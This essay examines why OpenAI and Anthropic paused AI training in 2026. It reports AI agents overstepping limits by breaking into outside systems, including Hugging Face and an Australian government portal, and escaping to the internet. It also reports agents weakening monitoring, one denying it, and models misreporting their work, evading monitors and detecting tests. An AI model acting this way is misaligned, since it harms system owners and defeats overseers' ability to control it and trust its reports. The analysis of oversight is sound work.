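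OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, it wrote that it had paused after the incident to strengthen its training infrastructure. Both statements can be true if two problems arose together. To the extent that OpenAI stopped because of Astra, it was following its own rule before any harm occurred, but to the extent that it stopped because of Hugging Face, it was repairing a failure without a written rule requiring it to.

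OpenAI also did not say who made the decision. By 19 August, several senior people had recently left the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). They included its heads of ethics and safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. An outside company had left internet access open by mistake. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported further misconduct by Mythos 5 in a test of its own. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the institute had counted 19 unsanctioned actions, most by Mythos 5 and two involving an OpenAI model.

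Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own cybersecurity tests. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to install live monitoring and strengthen its isolated test environments. By 31 August, the outside and internal tests and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still paused pending review or a better monitor.

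Anthropic paused only part of its work, and it did so to fix an existing problem. But in February the company had dropped its pledge to pause, and it paused anyway. It also seems to have disclosed the training pause only on 31 August, after much of the training had resumed, so publicity is unlikely to have been the original motive.

Other labs are harder to judge. Axios mentions that Meta reported a similar escape in internal testing, but neither Meta nor Google seems to have published a dated account comparable to OpenAI's or Anthropic's. A lab with no reported incidents could have contained its models well or looked less carefully.

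### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 20 September, one of its research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that staff received a top-priority alert within 12 minutes and that a reviewer acknowledged it three minutes later. But the model kept working for almost two and a half hours, until somebody stopped it by hand. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), an automatic shutdown that should have ended the run failed.

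OpenAI's new norm gave staff 30 minutes to dismiss such an alert or pause the run. In the norm's first publicly known test, detection worked, but stopping the run took roughly five times as long as allowed. OpenAI has not said why the people who knew about the alert didn't stop the run sooner. They may have trusted the automatic system to stop it.

OpenAI gave up more this time, abandoning the training of that model and pausing its most capable systems for 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that internal use of these models had also stopped. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences and fixed the flaws they found. On 1 October it resumed training without internet access, using stored copies of web pages. It announced this three weeks later in *Securing our frontier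 model training environment*.

Training offline is a serious concession for OpenAI, because its models need to learn how to use the web. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left the company in 2024, had told Fortune that cutting data centres off from the internet would practically mean moving research teams inside them. According to the Greek site InfoCom, he also doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. OpenAI found a less burdensome approach: researchers still work remotely, but the models see only stored web pages. OpenAI also wasn't quite alone, since Anthropic had cut internet access for its internal evaluations about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

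In early October, after the repairs, two OpenAI agents doing ordinary programming work weakened the company's monitoring, and one of them denied it. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the evaluators had not verified this.

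OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra during the September pause. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) reported that it did so because the model failed to meet safety standards. This was a preventive step, since the model had not reached the public.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That seems very similar to the second fault in the model OpenAI had withheld. GPT-6.2 may still be much better than GPT-6.1 on this, but without results for both on the same tests, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the model had improved enough or the company had relaxed its standard.

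| Action in 2026 | Who decided | Written rule | Cost | Had outsiders forced the issue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic moves about 150 engineers (April) | Its security team directed the effort | None cited | Most new product features, for a time | No |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks (summer) | Not disclosed | None for the break-in | "Great cost", with no figure | Yes, Hugging Face had gone public |
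| Anthropic discloses three intrusions (30 July) | Not disclosed | None cited | Embarrassment | Partly, since OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search |
| Anthropic pauses tests and some training (summer) | Not disclosed | None cited | Several weeks for the riskier training | Partly, since the British institute reported another incident |
| OpenAI slows work on Astra (7 August) | Not disclosed | *Preparedness Framework* | Delays to development and release | No direct demand known |
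| OpenAI pauses its most capable models (20 September) | Not disclosed | None cited | 11 days and an abandoned model | No direct demand known |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra (28 September) | Not disclosed | None cited | About seven weeks without a new flagship | No direct demand known |

### The late notice to Australia

In August OpenAI learned that its agents had intruded into an Australian government portal. It told the government on 10 September, between ten and forty days later. In July OpenAI had notified Hugging Face within about a day of linking its agents to the attack.

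Some of the delay may have been innocent. OpenAI was reviewing a huge amount of agent activity, and its staff had to work out what had happened and whom to contact. The Straits Times reports that by late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. But the owner of a compromised system can change passwords and look for stolen data while an investigation continues, and OpenAI should have contacted the owner of a government portal among the first.

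OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, while the Australian government still didn't know. The launch may not have caused the delay, but it shows that the company could finish demanding work in that period. A warning would have cost far less than the pauses did, so expense is a poor explanation for the delay. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had much less to gain by waiting because the victim had already announced the attack.

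### The monitorability of Astra

OpenAI had strongly endorsed monitoring its models through their written reasoning. On 26 August it reported how well its monitors would have worked against the Hugging Face attack. Six days later, The Information reported that a technique had made Astra more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI's leak inquiry suggests that the article was broadly right. In *Path to Astra*, published the same day as the article, OpenAI promised extra monitoring of the model's reasoning but did not mention that less of that reasoning might be visible.

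OpenAI publicly defends Astra by saying that monitoring is only one of three safeguards, along with training models to behave well and limiting what they can reach. Astra did well on behavior in one set of tests, in which OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack it in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI says it wants future models to behave so well that the monitors never have to step in. If that worked, losing some visibility would matter less.

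The critics answer that people need visible reasoning to find out whether it has worked. thezvi quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which also found that the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors in some tests and showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. Monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape if they had access to both the model's reasoning and its actions. But thezvi thinks OpenAI has no plan to reverse the trend, and he expects its monitoring to soon have little value where it matters most.

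The two findings are more worrying together. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, a perfect score is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use, and its written reasoning is one of the few ways to detect that its behaviour might differ. However, a model that can evade a monitor may never try to, and OpenAI itself published the results its critics now cite against it.

Anthropic found that it had accidentally broken a related norm by training on models' written reasoning in a fraction of its runs, which could teach a model to hide what it is really thinking. It rebuilt its training system partly to make this less likely. OpenAI appears to have chosen its technique deliberately, though some of its own researchers worried about designs of this kind. As far as outsiders can tell, when monitorability conflicted directly with capability, OpenAI chose capability and tried to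 make up for the loss elsewhere.

### Why the labs paused

Several motives could have led to the same pauses, the simplest being self-protection. In July OpenAI's agents also gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters, and any business would shut down software that was attacking its network.

Legal risk also explains a good deal. The Record noted that the Hugging Face attack would raise questions about liability, and California's attorney general sued in November. A second attack after an inadequate response to the first would have looked negligent, so a lawyer might have recommended the pauses of August and September even without caring about AI safety. Legal risk is a much weaker explanation for Anthropic's decisions in February and April, which concerned faults that hardly anyone outside the company could have known about.

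OpenAI may have withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because businesses don't want to buy an agent that exceeds its permissions and gives a misleading account of its work. The decision was costly, but both safety and sales favored it, so it provides little evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers wanted.

Prospective investors could have pushed OpenAI toward caution, because they might want to avoid another scandal, or toward release, because they might fear it was falling behind. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its stock market listing until 2027. Until someone documents what investors asked for, investor pressure could explain almost any decision. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, which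 may be a coincidence.

There is less evidence of pressure from Washington. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) quotes a White House official saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans to delay Astra. Donald Trump later called demands for a slowdown a hoax, so a company trying to please him had little reason to publicize a slowdown.

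Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, welcomed the August pause. In her view, pacing means that labs give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. For a person whom a model might harm next week, the motive hardly matters. It matters a lot for predicting what a lab will do when nobody is watching, and a few records would help with that:

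- **Minutes of the decisions.** A safety norm becomes more likely if safety staff proposed a pause before lawyers and communications staff got involved.
- **Restart criteria.** If a lab wrote them at the start of a pause and waited until it met them, safety probably set the timetable. If it changed them as a launch approached, the launch did.
- **The same tests on GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2.** These would show whether OpenAI fixed the faults it had named or learned to accept them.
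- **Delays that nobody outside would have noticed.** The most telling ones would involve a fault that made a model more dangerous without making it a worse product.

The hardest test would be a long pause while a competitor kept going. One of OpenAI's general pauses lasted two weeks and the other 11 days, and Anthropic was pausing some of its training during the same summer. Neither company has yet spent a year losing customers to the other because it was waiting for a safeguard to work.
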